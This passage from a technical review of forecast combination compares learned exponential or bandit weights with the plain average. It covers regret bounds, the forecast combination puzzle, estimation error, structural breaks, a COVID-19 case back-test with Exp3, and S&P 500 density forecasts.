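Liu and colleagues compared the learned weights with the plain average of the same controllers, which separates the benefit of the weights from that of having a varied pool. The interval score in the next table penalises wide intervals and intervals that miss the observed value, so lower is better. The two real series are hourly bicycle hires in Washington, DC, over a year, and electricity demand from 153 industrial firms in Ordos, China, recorded every 15 minutes for 100 days.

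| Data and point forecast | $L$ | Learned weights | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, constant mean | 500 | 3.705 | 3.757 |
| Simulation, gradual change | 500 | 5.267 | 5.323 |
| Simulation, sudden jumps | 500 | 4.507 | 4.558 |
| Bicycles, random walk | 168 | 6.03 | 5.98 |
| Bicycles, exponential smoothing | 168 | 4.65 | 4.68 |
| Bicycles, neural network | 168 | 2.84 | 2.83 |
| Bicycles, average of six models | 168 | 3.57 | 3.61 |
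| Electricity, random walk | 672 | 4.82 | 4.80 |
| Electricity, exponential smoothing | 672 | 3.45 | 3.48 |
| Electricity, neural network | 672 | 3.23 | 3.25 |
| Electricity, average of six models | 672 | 3.25 | 3.29 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that their intervals are narrower than those of a single standard controller, by 4.8% to 6.6% for bicycles and 1.7% to 3.3% for electricity, with nearly the same share of hits. The advantage over the plain average is smaller. The learned weights have the better interval score in five of the eight real cases, and no difference is larger than about 1.2%. They also have the better score in all three simulations, but the largest gain, 1.4%, comes from the series in which nothing changes. The learned weights seem mainly to reflect which controllers are good throughout, which a full history would also have shown. They are also a little riskier after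 a change. In the simulation with jumps, the lowest share of hits over any 500 rounds was 87.3% on average with learned weights and 88.8% with the plain average.

For both real series, $L$ was one week (168 hours or 672 quarter-hours). Liu and colleagues didn't try a second value on the same data, so we can't tell from their results how much the choice of time scale matters.

### Weighting several windows instead of choosing one

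A user who can't decide between window lengths can run several and weight their forecasts by past performance. Yoshida, Hatano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Online Prediction Using Weighted Windows*, did this for input windows. They fitted the same straight-line regression to the last 1, 2, 3, ... up to $M$ observations, treated the results as $M$ forecasters and combined them with exponential weights. For squared error with values between 0 and 1, the regret against the best single input window is at most $2\ln M$, however long the series. This bound is 7.8 for $M=50$ and grows slowly as more windows are added.

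They also built a version with small adaptive regret, using a method by Elad Hazan and C. Seshadhri. It starts a new copy of the rule in every round and combines the copies. Most copies are short-lived, which limits the computation. A copy that starts in an odd-numbered round lasts 5 rounds, and one that starts in round 96, which is $3\times2^5$, lasts 129. The number of active copies grows only with the logarithm of the length of the series, and any stretch has a copy that started in its first half and is still running at the end.

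On four artificial series of 1,000 rounds and on 6,311 daily values of the Nikkei share index, the weighted windows generally came close to the best single window in hindsight. An older method that changes its window when it detects a shift did better on the series with gradual change, but badly on the one with isolated outliers. The more adaptive version of the weighted windows, which has the stronger guarantee, did slightly worse than the simple one on the Nikkei data and generally on the artificial series too.

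Shalizi and colleagues instead grow the pool by adding a new model every $\tau$ rounds. Each new model is fitted only to data from the most recent block onwards, and all the models keep updating. The oldest model always uses the full record and the youngest only the last few observations, so the pool includes a suitable model both for a stable series and for one that has just changed. They weight the models using fixed share, with equal shares for the models that exist at that moment. The switching bound changes very little, because the final number of models enters it only through a logarithm.

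They tried this on 252 quarters of US GDP growth, from 1947 to 2010, adding a new autoregression (a linear forecast from past values) every four years. The total loss stayed close to that of a more elaborate model, even though that model used a trend estimated partly from later data. The guarantee was weak on such a short record. For losses between 0 and 1 and the 15 switches they allowed, the bound is about 111 over 252 quarters, or 0.44 a quarter.

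Both studies vary the *input* window, so they choose between differently fitted models. The same method works for the look-back window $W$. A user can compute the windowed weights for, say, $W=10$, 30, 100 and 300 and for the full history, which gives five combined forecasts each round. A second layer of exponential weights then combines those five. For squared error with errors of at most 1, the second layer's total regret against the best of the five is at most $2\ln5$, or about 3.2. Adding the plain average as a sixth forecast raises this bound to about 3.6 and guarantees that the total squared error never exceeds that of equal weights by more than this amount.

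This second layer also provides the guarantee that a hard window lacks, because its pool includes the full-history rule. It can't produce a gain if every window in the list is either too short to average out the noise or too long to keep up with the changes. Its guarantee is relative to a single fixed window length, so if the best length changes over time, the second layer needs fixed share too.

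### When losses arrive late

With forecasts for $h$ steps ahead, the newest loss known in round $t$ is that of the forecast issued in round $t-h$. If $\ell_{i,s}$ now denotes the loss of the forecast that $i$ *issued* in round $s$, the windowed weights become

$$w_{i,t}\;\propto\;\exp\left(-\eta\sum_{s=t-h-W+1}^{t-h}\ell_{i,s}\right).$$

The delay adds $h-1$ rounds to the reaction time. In the opening example, with $W=20$, the weights favour the wrong forecaster for 10 rounds after the swap with one-step forecasts and for 19 rounds with ten-step forecasts. A shorter window can't remove the extra nine rounds, and it adds noise. At long horizons, adapting helps only if the best forecaster stays best for correspondingly longer.

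A simple construction limits the cost in regret. The user runs $h$ separate copies of exponential weights and takes them in turn, so that with $h=10$ the first copy handles rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on. By the time a copy's turn comes round again, its previous loss is known. Each copy has $T/h$ rounds, and the bounds add up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{hT\ln N}{2}}.$$

With ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, forecasting ten steps ahead raises the regret bound from 34 to 107. Gatmiry and Schneider treat late losses as one case of a general problem in which each round has its own list of visible losses. Their rule runs exponential weights along chains of rounds, where the losses from all earlier rounds in a chain are visible at each later one, and then averages across the chains. They prove that its regret is within a constant factor of the best possible when delays are fixed or when losses arrive in batches,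 such as once a month.

For mixable losses the bound grows by the full factor $h$ instead of its square root. In Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2017), in *Long-Term Online Smoothing Prediction Using Expert Advice*, each forecaster predicts many steps ahead in every round, so several of its forecasts for the same day exist, some older than others. Their rule treats every issue date as a separate forecaster. An older forecast has seen less data, but a recent outlier can't have distorted it. The regret is at most

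$$\frac h\eta\big(\ln N+2\ln(T-h+1)\big).$$

For ten forecasters, 1,000 rounds and $h=10$, the term for choosing among issue dates is 13.8, compared with 2.3 for choosing among forecasters. Keeping the old forecasts in the pool therefore makes the guarantee about seven times weaker, so it is worth doing only if the newest forecasts often overreact.

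## Why equal weights are hard to beat

Econometricians object to all these rules because the plain average, which ignores past losses, often forecasts better than weights estimated from them. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than an autoregression. Combinations often did better than the autoregression, and the most successful ones, such as the mean, reacted least to recent performance. Stock and Watson named this recurring result the *forecast combination puzzle*. It is a puzzle because equal weights are one of the possible sets of weights, so the best set can't do worse than equal weights.

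Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the success of equal weights to estimation error. The best weights have to be estimated, and estimates from a short record can be further from them than equal weights are.

### How long a record two forecasters need

Suppose two forecasters have no systematic bias, error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and errors with correlation $\rho$. If the first gets weight $w$, the variance of the combined error is

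$$V(w)=w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Write $D=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$ for the variance of the difference between the two errors. The best weight, and the cost of any other, are then

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{D},\qquad V(w)=V(w^*)+D\,(w-w^*)^2.$$

Using one half therefore costs $(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)^2/(4D)$, which is tiny when the variances are close. A weight estimated by regression on $W$ past rounds costs $V(w^*)/(W-2)$ on average, if the errors are normal and independent over time. The two costs are equal at

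$$W=2+\frac{4\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)^2}.$$

If two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.2 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best combination gives the first forecast a weight of 0.59 and has an error variance of 0.815. Equal weights give 0.824, only 1.1% more. Estimating the best weight from 30 rounds of data adds 3.6% to the minimum variance, and estimated weights beat equal weights only after 92 rounds, or 23 years of quarterly data.

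| Ratio of error variances | Best weight on the better forecaster | Extra variance with equal weights | Break-even $W$, best weight estimated | Break-even $W$, inverse-variance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.3% | 332 | 110 |
| 1.2 | 0.59 | 1.1% | 92 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 5.6% | 20 | under 10 |
| 2.0 | 0.82 | 16.7% | 8 | under 10 |

The last column is for the simplest Bates and Granger scheme, which weights forecasters by the inverse of their squared errors and ignores the correlation. Van Eijk and Ghosh prove that inverse-variance weights are optimal when the errors are uncorrelated. Here the errors are correlated, so the scheme estimates a weight of 0.55 instead of the best weight, 0.59, but its estimates are much less noisy. When the two variances are nearly equal, their sampling variance is about $(1-\rho)^2$ times that of the estimated best weight, or a quarter at a correlation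 of 0.5 and a hundredth at 0.9. Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlations for this reason.

In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues simulated the two-forecaster case a million times for each setting. Each value of their series depended on the previous two values, with coefficients $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. One forecaster used only the latest value and the other only the value before it. Both knew the true parameters they needed, so any estimation error came from estimating the weights from 30 observations. The table gives the variance of the combined forecast's error.

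| $\phi_1,\ \phi_2$ | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weight | Best weight, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| −0.8, −0.8 | 2.284 | 2.301 | 2.368 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 1.222 | 1.224 | 1.269 |
| 0.5, −0.8 | 1.772 | 1.675 | 1.672 |
| 0.5, −0.9 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When the two coefficients are equal, so are the forecasters' error variances. In every such setting, estimating the best weight raised the combined variance by 3.5% to 4.0%, close to the 3.6% from the formula. In the last row, where the forecasters differ a lot, estimating the weight lowered the variance by 16%. Inverse-variance weights achieved most of that reduction and barely raised the variance in the other cases.

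Estimation error grows with the number of forecasters. With $N$ forecasters, the regression has $N-1$ free weights, and estimating them adds $V(w^*)(N-1)/(W-N)$ to the error variance on average. For ten forecasters, that is 45% of the minimum variance with 30 rounds and 10% with 100 rounds. Wang and colleagues describe work by Graham Elliott, who derived limits on how much the best weights can gain over equal weights and found that the gain is often too small to offset the estimation error.

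### How the pool favours the average

Equal weights are optimal if all forecasters' errors have the same variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this result to probability forecasts. If all forecasters perform equally well in expectation, the best fixed weights are those that maximise the expected disagreement between the forecasters. These weights are equal under one further assumption.

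Real pools are often close to this because someone has already removed the bad forecasters. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, tested this screening on simulated data in which 7 of 20 variables mattered. They ranked 20 linear models, the best of each size, and combined the top-ranked ones using either a plain average or weights learned by AFTER, a form of exponential weighting. With only the top 10% of models in the pool, AFTER's mean squared error was 0.2% lower than the plain average's. With the top 80%, it was 5.5% lower. Adding a useless forecaster or a copy of an existing one also made the plain average worse, while AFTER hardly changed. They also suspect publication bias, since researchers have little reason to stress the plain average when it does badly.

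Failing to beat the average by a statistically significant margin is also weak evidence that no gain exists. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that the usual way of producing combinations gives accuracy tests low power, which favours the average. More efficient estimation avoids this problem where it is feasible. Small gains are hard to detect in any case. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.2, even a user who knew the best weight would need about 1,440 rounds before its average advantage over equal weights reached two standard errors. That is roughly sixteen times the break-even window, so learned weights could be better for a long time before a test detected it.

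The plain average can also be improved in some cases where no other weights on the same forecasts would do better. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, considers forecasters who all see the same public information and each have some private information. Suppose there are ten, and the public signal and each private signal have an error variance of 1. Each forecaster does best by weighting the two signals equally, for an error variance of 0.5. The average of the ten forecasts has a variance of 0.275, because the error in the public signal is common to all ten and doesn't average out. Someone who saw all eleven signals could reach 0.091. By symmetry, no other weights on the ten forecasts would help. But a user who also has the public forecast can reach 0.091 by moving the average away from it by 82% of the gap between them. This requires a negative weight on the public forecast, so no convex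 combination can do it.

### Which regret bounds cover equal weights

In the two-forecaster example, the error variance is 1 for the better forecaster and 0.824 for the equal-weight average. A rule with zero regret against the best single forecaster would therefore have a mean squared error 21% higher than the equal-weight average. Ballarin and colleagues also use the best single model as the comparator, so a rule can satisfy their bounds and still do worse than equal weights.

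Qian and colleagues call this case *combining for improvement*, because a mixture can beat every forecaster in the pool. In *combining for adaptation*, one forecaster is already as good as any mixture, and the task is to find it. They simulated both:

- For improvement, each of two forecasters saw one of two independent variables that drove the outcome. If each variable contributes as much variance as the noise, either forecaster's mean squared error is a third higher than the plain average's in the long run. The plain average beat AFTER.
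- For adaptation, one forecaster used the true model and the other predicted a constant. With signal and noise of equal variance, the plain average's error is 25% higher than the better forecaster's in the long run. AFTER was the best choice.

So the puzzle can come from applying a rule that targets the best forecaster to a pool in which the best mixture is much better. But targeting the best mixture adds more loss in the worst case. Qian and colleagues cite results by Yuhong Yang showing that the unavoidable worst-case extra loss per round is of order $(\ln N)/T$ for matching the best forecaster and $(N/T)\ln(1+T/N)$ for matching the best convex combination, when $T$ exceeds $N^2$. For ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, the second is 20 times the first, apart from constants.

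The gradient version's regret bound covers equal weights because it compares against the best fixed combination. Bounds against the best single forecaster, or the best sequence of forecasters (switching regret), cover equal weights only if the plain average is in the pool. For example, if one forecaster is always 1 too high and another is always 1 too low, every sequence of the two has a squared error of 1 per round, while the plain average has no error.

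Adding the plain average to the pool carries a smaller error penalty than aiming for the best mixture. Qian and colleagues add it through a second layer of AFTER, which combines the plain average, a regression-based combination and the output of the first layer. The mean squared error of this second layer exceeds that of the plain average by at most a constant divided by $T$. In their simulations, it stayed close to the plain average when the regression weights were noisy and close to the regression when those weights were reliable.

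The user can further limit how much worse the rule does than equal weights by giving the plain average a larger starting weight. If that weight is $p$, the term $\ln N$ in the bound for squared error becomes $\ln(1/p)$. With ten forecasters, errors of at most 1 and $p=0.9$, the rule's total squared error can exceed that of equal weights by at most 0.21, compared with 4.8 if the average and the ten forecasters all start with the same weight. However, the bound against each single forecaster rises from 4.8 to 9.2.

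### Leaving equal weights slowly

Exponential weights are less exposed to estimation error than a regression because they start from equal weights and move only as losses accumulate. The weights are the exact solution of

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_i w_iL_i+\frac1\eta\sum_i w_i\ln(Nw_i),$$

where $L_i$ is forecaster $i$'s total loss and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The second term is zero at equal weights and positive everywhere else. A low learning rate makes it large, so the rate acts as *shrinkage*, a deliberate pull of an estimate towards a safe default.

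The next table compares several rules after 30 rounds of the example with variances of 1 and 1.2. It shows approximately how much each rule's expected variance exceeds the minimum of 0.815.

| Rule | Extra variance |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.009 |
| Best weight, estimated by regression | 0.029 |
| The same estimate, moved 76% of the way back to one half | 0.007 |
| Inverse-variance weight | 0.009 |
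| Exponential weights, $\eta=0.015$ | 0.007 |
| Exponential weights, $\eta=0.043$ | 0.013 |
| Exponential weights, $\eta=0.1$ | 0.048 |
| All weight on the better forecaster | 0.185 |

A rate of 0.015 is about the best for this example and does slightly better than equal weights. The rate of 0.043, from the worst-case formula for squared errors that differ by at most 10, does slightly worse than equal weights. So the reply holds only for a well-chosen rate, and even then the gain is about 0.25% of the total variance. A user who didn't know the two variances could easily choose a rate that loses more than this.

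The learning rate can't correct the formula's target, however. Without the penalty term, the formula would put all the weight on the best single forecaster. At $\eta=0.015$ with a full history, the typical weight on the better forecaster passes the ideal 0.59 after about 120 rounds. After about 250 rounds it is above 0.68, which is further from the ideal than 0.5 is. From then on equal weights are better, and their advantage grows with more data. A short look-back window $W$ prevents this by limiting how far apart the total losses can drift, so it helps even if nothing ever changes.

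Francis Diebold and Minchul Shin's *egalitarian ridge regression* (2019) aims at the best mixture instead. It chooses weights $b_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_{t}\Big(y_t-\sum_i b_if_{i,t}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i\Big(b_i-\frac1N\Big)^2.$$

With two forecasters whose weights sum to one, each weight lies a fraction $S/(S+2\lambda)$ of the way from one half to its regression estimate, where $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between the two forecasts. A longer record makes $S$ larger, so the weights move closer to the regression estimates. The table's third row uses the best fraction for that example, 24%. In practice the user has to choose $\lambda$ from the same short record.

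*No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (Su, 2021) combined this regression with Hedge, using forecasts of euro-area growth by 21 experts in the European Central Bank's survey. For each committee size from 1 to 21, an optimiser picked the experts and set their weights by egalitarian ridge regression on 16 past quarters. Hedge then weighted the 21 committees. The next table sums Su's reported squared errors, in squared percentage points.

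| Rule | Late 2016 to end of 2019 (13 quarters) | First three quarters of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.77 | 299.1 |
| Hedge on the individual experts | 5.76 | 298.6 |
| Hedge on the committees | 6.02 | 296.9 |

Neither version of the committees has been tested on enough quarters to establish an advantage over equal weights. Su concludes that the first version did about as well as equal weights before the pandemic and better during it. Its total loss was 4% higher than that of equal weights before the pandemic and 0.7% lower in 2020. About 70% of the 2020 gain came from one quarter, when the equal-weight forecast was off by 15.82 percentage points and the committees' forecast by 15.78. The second version, which made each forecast after the latest growth figure was available, did better, with losses 2.6% below equal weights before 2020 and 2.3% below in 2020.

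The regret bound doesn't help on such a short record. Even if the user guesses the largest committee loss correctly, the bound per quarter is $3\sqrt{\ln 21/T}$ times that loss, which exceeds the loss itself until 28 quarters have passed. Su also reports that the experts' errors had similar variances and correlations of around 0.995, which would explain why equal weights did well. But the three quarters of 2020 account for almost all of the variance in the 35-quarter sample, so the correlations mainly show that the pandemic surprised all 21 experts by about the same amount.

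### Breaks and the choice of window

Equal weights have another advantage when a series has structural breaks (lasting changes in how it behaves), because they don't depend on a record that can go out of date. Qian and colleagues simulated series of 150 points in which the process changed after points 50 and 100. They combined six autoregressions and changed only the window for the weights, so the models' input windows can't explain the differences. The table gives mean squared error over the last 100 points, relative to the plain average.

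| Window for the weights | Regression | Inverse-variance weights | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1.026 | 1.005 | 1.047 |
| 40 rounds | 1.060 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 20 rounds | 1.64 | 0.980 | 0.952 |

Shortening the window took AFTER from 4.7% worse than the plain average to 4.8% better. Regression had to estimate six weights from as few as 20 points, so shortening the window made its forecasts much worse. But the breaks in these series were unusually severe. Qian and colleagues drew the four coefficients for the first 50 points at random between 0 and 1. In 96% of such draws the coefficients add up to more than 1, which makes the series grow exponentially until the first break. Gains on calmer series would probably be smaller.

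Even when the date of a break is known, it can be better to start the window earlier. M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed this in 2007 for the data used to fit a regression model. Data from before the break bias the estimates but make them less variable, so including some can reduce the forecast error. The same trade-off applies to weights. Suppose the two forecasters in the example swapped error variances 20 rounds ago, so that the best weight on the first fell from 0.59 to 0.41. Regression weights estimated from those 20 rounds alone add about 0.045 to the variance. Including 30 rounds from before the break reduces the extra variance to about 0.030, close to the minimum for any window. Equal weights add only 0.009, so no window makes this estimator worth using here.

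The result reverses when the forecasters differ more. With variances of 1 and 2, weights learned from the 20 rounds since the swap have an excess loss of about 0.05, against 0.16 for equal weights. Adding the 30 older rounds raises the learned weights' excess loss to 0.25. The best window therefore depends on the size and date of the break and on the gap between the forecasters, all of which a user has to estimate from the same losses. Cross-validation, which tries several window lengths on past data and keeps the best, is one way to choose, but Su notes that forecasters rarely use it.

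## Back-tests on short series: epidemics and the economy

Karami and colleagues tested learned weights against the plain average on series so short that regret bounds are of little help. They forecast daily COVID-19 cases in the United States during three waves, from June to September 2020, November 2020 to February 2021, and July to October 2021. Two of their ten models simulate transmission by moving people between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. Three fit growth curves to the cumulative count. The other five extend the recent daily counts: an ARIMA model (here a regression on the latest change), a random walk with drift, exponential growth, simple exponential smoothing, and Holt's method, which adds a trend to the smoothing.

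Karami and colleagues use two window designs. In the fixed design, they fit the models to 10 days of data and forecast the next 5 or 10 days. In the growing design, they fit them to 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80 days, always from the same starting day, and forecast the next 10 or 30. Three waves, two designs and two horizons per design make 12 configurations, and each configuration's result is an average over six windows.

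For every window, they make 300 noisy copies of the case counts, refit all ten models to each copy and run Exp3 on it. *Averaged Exp3* averages the models' forecasts using the resulting weights. *Sampled Exp3* uses the weights as probabilities to draw one model at random for each future day, and takes that model's forecast. Both versions compute the median and the prediction intervals from the 300 trajectories this produces.

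### A score that rewards wide intervals

The main measure is the *weighted interval score* (WIS), which judges a median and a set of intervals together. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac2\alpha\max(l-y,0)+\frac2\alpha\max(y-u,0).$$

The WIS combines 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%, with the error of the median $m$:

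$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac1{11.5}\left[\frac12|y-m|+\sum_\alpha\frac\alpha2\,\mathrm{IS}_\alpha\right].$$

A lower WIS is better. If every interval shrinks to a single point, the WIS equals the absolute error. Widening the 95% interval by 1,000 cases adds 25 to the total inside the brackets, while an observation 1,000 cases outside the interval adds 1,000. Widening intervals that are too narrow can therefore improve a method's score a lot, even if its central forecast gets no better.

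The next table gives averages over the 12 configurations. RMSE is the root mean squared error of the median forecast. *ε-greedy* is another bandit rule, which picks a model at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the lowest total error so far. Each model's weight is its share of the picks.

| Method | Mean WIS | RMSE | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Width of that interval | Lower WIS than equal weights |
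|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Exp3 | 24,439 | 42,718 | 90.8% | 203,882 | 6 of 12 |
| Averaged Exp3 | 24,773 | 41,817 | 81.8% | 131,529 | 9 of 12 |
| Sampled ε-greedy | 24,898 | 43,747 | 89.8% | 184,368 | 5 of 12 |
| Inverse-score weights | 24,915 | 40,029 | 75.8% | 117,441 | 6 of 12 |
| Exponential smoothing alone | 25,152 | 37,794 | 52.6% | 53,586 | 6 of 12 |
| Equal weights | 25,381 | 41,220 | 76.3% | 115,519 | |
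| Last value repeated | 26,450 | 42,088 | 73.9% | 100,105 | 5 of 12 |

Sampled Exp3 lowers the mean WIS by 3.7% relative to equal weights, and averaged Exp3 lowers it by 2.4%. Both have a higher RMSE than equal weights, so their advantage can't come from better central forecasts. Inverse-score weights, which are inversely proportional to each model's WIS on the fitting data, lower the WIS by 1.8% and also lower the RMSE.

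The ranking also depends on the third wave, which dominates the averages because its scores were about six times as high as those in the first wave. In raw WIS, every version of Exp3 did slightly or clearly worse than equal weights over the first two waves combined, so its whole advantage comes from the third. The next table avoids this problem by giving the percentage difference from equal weights in each configuration. Negative numbers are improvements.

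| Window, wave and horizon | Averaged Exp3 | Sampled Exp3 | Inverse-score weights | Lowest WIS of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, wave 1, 5 days | +0.7% | +1.2% | +0.6% | Exponential smoothing |
| Fixed, wave 1, 10 days | +5.9% | +12.2% | +2.1% | Exponential smoothing |
| Fixed, wave 2, 5 days | −0.9% | +2.4% | −8.6% | Exponential smoothing |
| Fixed, wave 2, 10 days | +10.2% | +18.7% | −7.9% | ARIMA |
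| Fixed, wave 3, 5 days | −6.3% | −15.0% | +0.5% | Exponential smoothing |
| Fixed, wave 3, 10 days | −3.4% | −8.1% | +2.7% | Exponential smoothing |
| Growing, wave 1, 10 days | −3.9% | −3.0% | −2.5% | Averaged Exp3 |
| Growing, wave 1, 30 days | −0.1% | +6.3% | +10.6% | Averaged Exp3 |
| Growing, wave 2, 10 days | −4.4% | −3.8% | −14.5% | Holt's method |
| Growing, wave 2, 30 days | −4.0% | +6.5% | −2.6% | Averaged Exp3 |
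| Growing, wave 3, 10 days | −3.8% | −15.3% | +0.7% | Holt's method |
| Growing, wave 3, 30 days | −3.8% | −2.9% | −0.3% | Holt's method |
| Average | −1.2% | −0.1% | −1.6% | |

Measured this way, the order reverses. Inverse-score weights come first and sampled Exp3 is level with equal weights.

### Ten days against eighty

Exp3 had the best WIS in three of the six growing-window configurations, two of them by 0.1% or less, and in none of the six fixed-window configurations. With growing windows, averaged Exp3 beat equal weights in all six configurations, by 3.3% on average. With fixed windows, it was 1.0% worse on average. At 10 days, the only horizon both designs share, it was 4.1% better than equal weights with growing windows and 4.2% worse with fixed ones.

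The input window grew along with Exp3's look-back window, and the models improved, so these results don't establish that Exp3 needs to look back at least 30 days. At the 10-day horizon, the WIS of the plain average was 40% lower with growing windows in the first wave, 3% lower in the second and 11% lower in the third. The score for repeating the last value, which doesn't depend on window length, differed by at most about 3% between the two designs, so the days to be forecast were about equally hard in both. Much of the improvement therefore came from the longer input window.

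The losses are a bigger obstacle, because a weighting rule can't find the best forecaster if they rank the models in the wrong order. Exp3 learned from how well each model reproduced the days it had been fitted to, but a model can fit those days well and still forecast badly. In the fixed windows of the first wave, the simplest transmission model had the lowest RMSE on the fitting data but only the sixth lowest over the next five days. In the second wave, exponential growth had the worst fit of all ten models and the lowest RMSE over the next five days. Exponential smoothing forecast 16% to 31% better than averaged Exp3 in every fixed-window configuration, but it never had the best fit in any of them.

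Karami and colleagues acknowledge this problem and explain that refitting the epidemic models to parts of a ten-day window would have given unstable estimates. A longer window may make the fitting errors a better guide to the forecast errors, since a flexible curve can follow ten points more closely than eighty. That would help any rule that learns from fitting errors, however far back it looks.

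The forecasts also use the average of Exp3's weights over the window instead of the final weights. In a ten-day window, the first day's loss influences nine of the ten sets of weights in that average, the ninth day's influences one, and the tenth day's influences none. In an 80-day window, the first 40 days have roughly three times the influence of the last 40. This is the opposite of discounting, and it makes the rule slow to react to a turn in the epidemic near the end of the window.

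Separating the two windows would require the four runs described at the start. The weights would also have to be based on genuine forecast errors, which a user can collect by forecasting from earlier dates in the same wave.

### How much did Exp3 learn?

All ten losses were available every day, and the study's version of Exp3 needed them to rescale the squared errors so that the best model earned a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0. But it then drew one model and updated the weights using only that model's reward. It also used the reward form of Exp3 without forced exploration, in which one lucky draw can lift a model's share from 10% to 49%, as the earlier ten-round example showed.

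A sensitivity table in the study can be used to estimate how much the weights contributed. It includes ε-greedy with ε = 1, which picks models at random regardless of their losses. The sampled version of this setting scores 24,642, which is 739 lower than equal weights. Sampled Exp3 scores 942 lower than equal weights, so picking at random achieves 78% of Exp3's improvement.

The reason is that drawing one model at a time widens the intervals. Suppose five models forecast 80,000 cases and five forecast 120,000. Equal weights average these to 100,000 in each of the 300 copies, apart from the noise in the data, so the interval is narrow. Random draws give 80,000 in half the copies and 120,000 in the other half, so the interval covers both. Every combination in the study had intervals that were too narrow on average, so the extra width helped. The right benchmark for sampled Exp3 is therefore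 random sampling with equal probabilities, and against that its advantage falls to about 200, or 0.8%.

Random weights also helped the averaged version. With ε = 1, averaged ε-greedy scores 24,961, which is 420 below equal weights. This gain is 69% as large as that of averaged Exp3, and it arises because the weights differ by chance from one copy to the next, which spreads out the trajectories.

The ten-day windows allow a more direct check, and in them learning from one model at a time had no visible effect. The study's default formula for a window of $m$ days, $\varepsilon=\sqrt{10/m}$, gives ε = 1 when $m=10$, so the default ε-greedy rule also chose at random in the fixed design. Over the six fixed-window configurations, its sampled version had a mean WIS of 26,335, against 26,287 for sampled Exp3. The difference is 0.2%, and each rule did better in three configurations. Results were similar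 in a supplementary analysis of Alabama's first wave, where sampled Exp3 scored 519 and 508 at the two horizons and random choice scored 524 and 506.

The sensitivity table also includes different values of Exp3's learning rate. The study uses the standard formula given earlier, which gives a rate of 0.21 for ten days and 0.076 for eighty.

| Learning rate | Sampled Exp3, WIS | Averaged Exp3, WIS | Averaged Exp3, RMSE | Averaged Exp3, width of the 95% interval |
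|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the formula | 24,454 | 25,171 | 41,222 | 116,606 |
| The formula | 24,431 | 24,574 | 41,565 | 135,156 |
| Twice the formula | 24,100 | 24,008 | 41,869 | 167,483 |
| Five times | 25,069 | 25,059 | 43,573 | 195,237 |
| Ten times | 25,343 | 25,447 | 44,847 | 195,316 |

Twice the formula value gives the best WIS for both versions, but the central forecasts of averaged Exp3 get worse at every step and its intervals get wider. A high rate puts most of the weight in each copy on whichever model the draws happened to favour, so the averaged version starts to behave like the sampled one. The improvement in WIS again comes mostly from the wider intervals.

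Random variation is large compared with these differences. At the formula value, averaged Exp3 scores 24,574 in the sensitivity table and 24,773 in the main results. The two runs used the same data and settings but differ by 198, about a third of the rule's advantage over equal weights.

Past losses seem to be somewhat informative, and ε-greedy used them better than Exp3 did. With ε at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, its sampled version scores between 23,850 and 24,049, 2.4% to 3.2% better than choosing at random. Its averaged version has an RMSE 1.5% to 2.2% below that of equal weights, so the central forecasts improve too. Unlike Exp3, ε-greedy adds up the losses of all ten models. The study didn't include exponential weights with full information, the obvious rule for this setting.

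### A similar effect in daily share prices

Sancetta (2005), in *Forecasting Distributions with Experts Advice*, tested exponential weights and fixed share on a much longer series, daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from January 1970 to March 2005, which gave 8,600 forecasts after a start-up period. Each of 66 forecasters predicted the next day's return as a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a variance. Thirty-six used exponential smoothing with settings from 5 to 160, so the pool covered a range of input windows. The other 30 averaged over past days that had followed returns similar to the most recent ones. The combined forecast was a weighted mixture of the 66 distributions, and the loss was the negative logarithm of the density a forecast gave to the actual return.

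For this loss the learning rate is 1 and needs no tuning. The look-back window had no cut-off. The regret of ordinary exponential weights can't exceed $\ln66=4.19$, however long the series.

| Forecast | Total loss | Largest loss on one day |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 11,226.73 | 86.86 |
| Exponential weights | 11,230.92 | 86.86 |
| Fixed share | 11,126.50 | 27.29 |
| Variable share | 11,125.45 | 27.56 |
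| Best forecaster each day, in hindsight | 6,976.02 | 23.89 |

The regret of exponential weights was 4.19, the most that the theory allows. Regret reaches this maximum when one forecaster ends so far ahead that the others get almost no weight, and here the final weights were 1 for the leading forecaster and 0 for the rest. That forecaster estimated the mean with the slowest setting, 160, and the variance with a faster one, 40.

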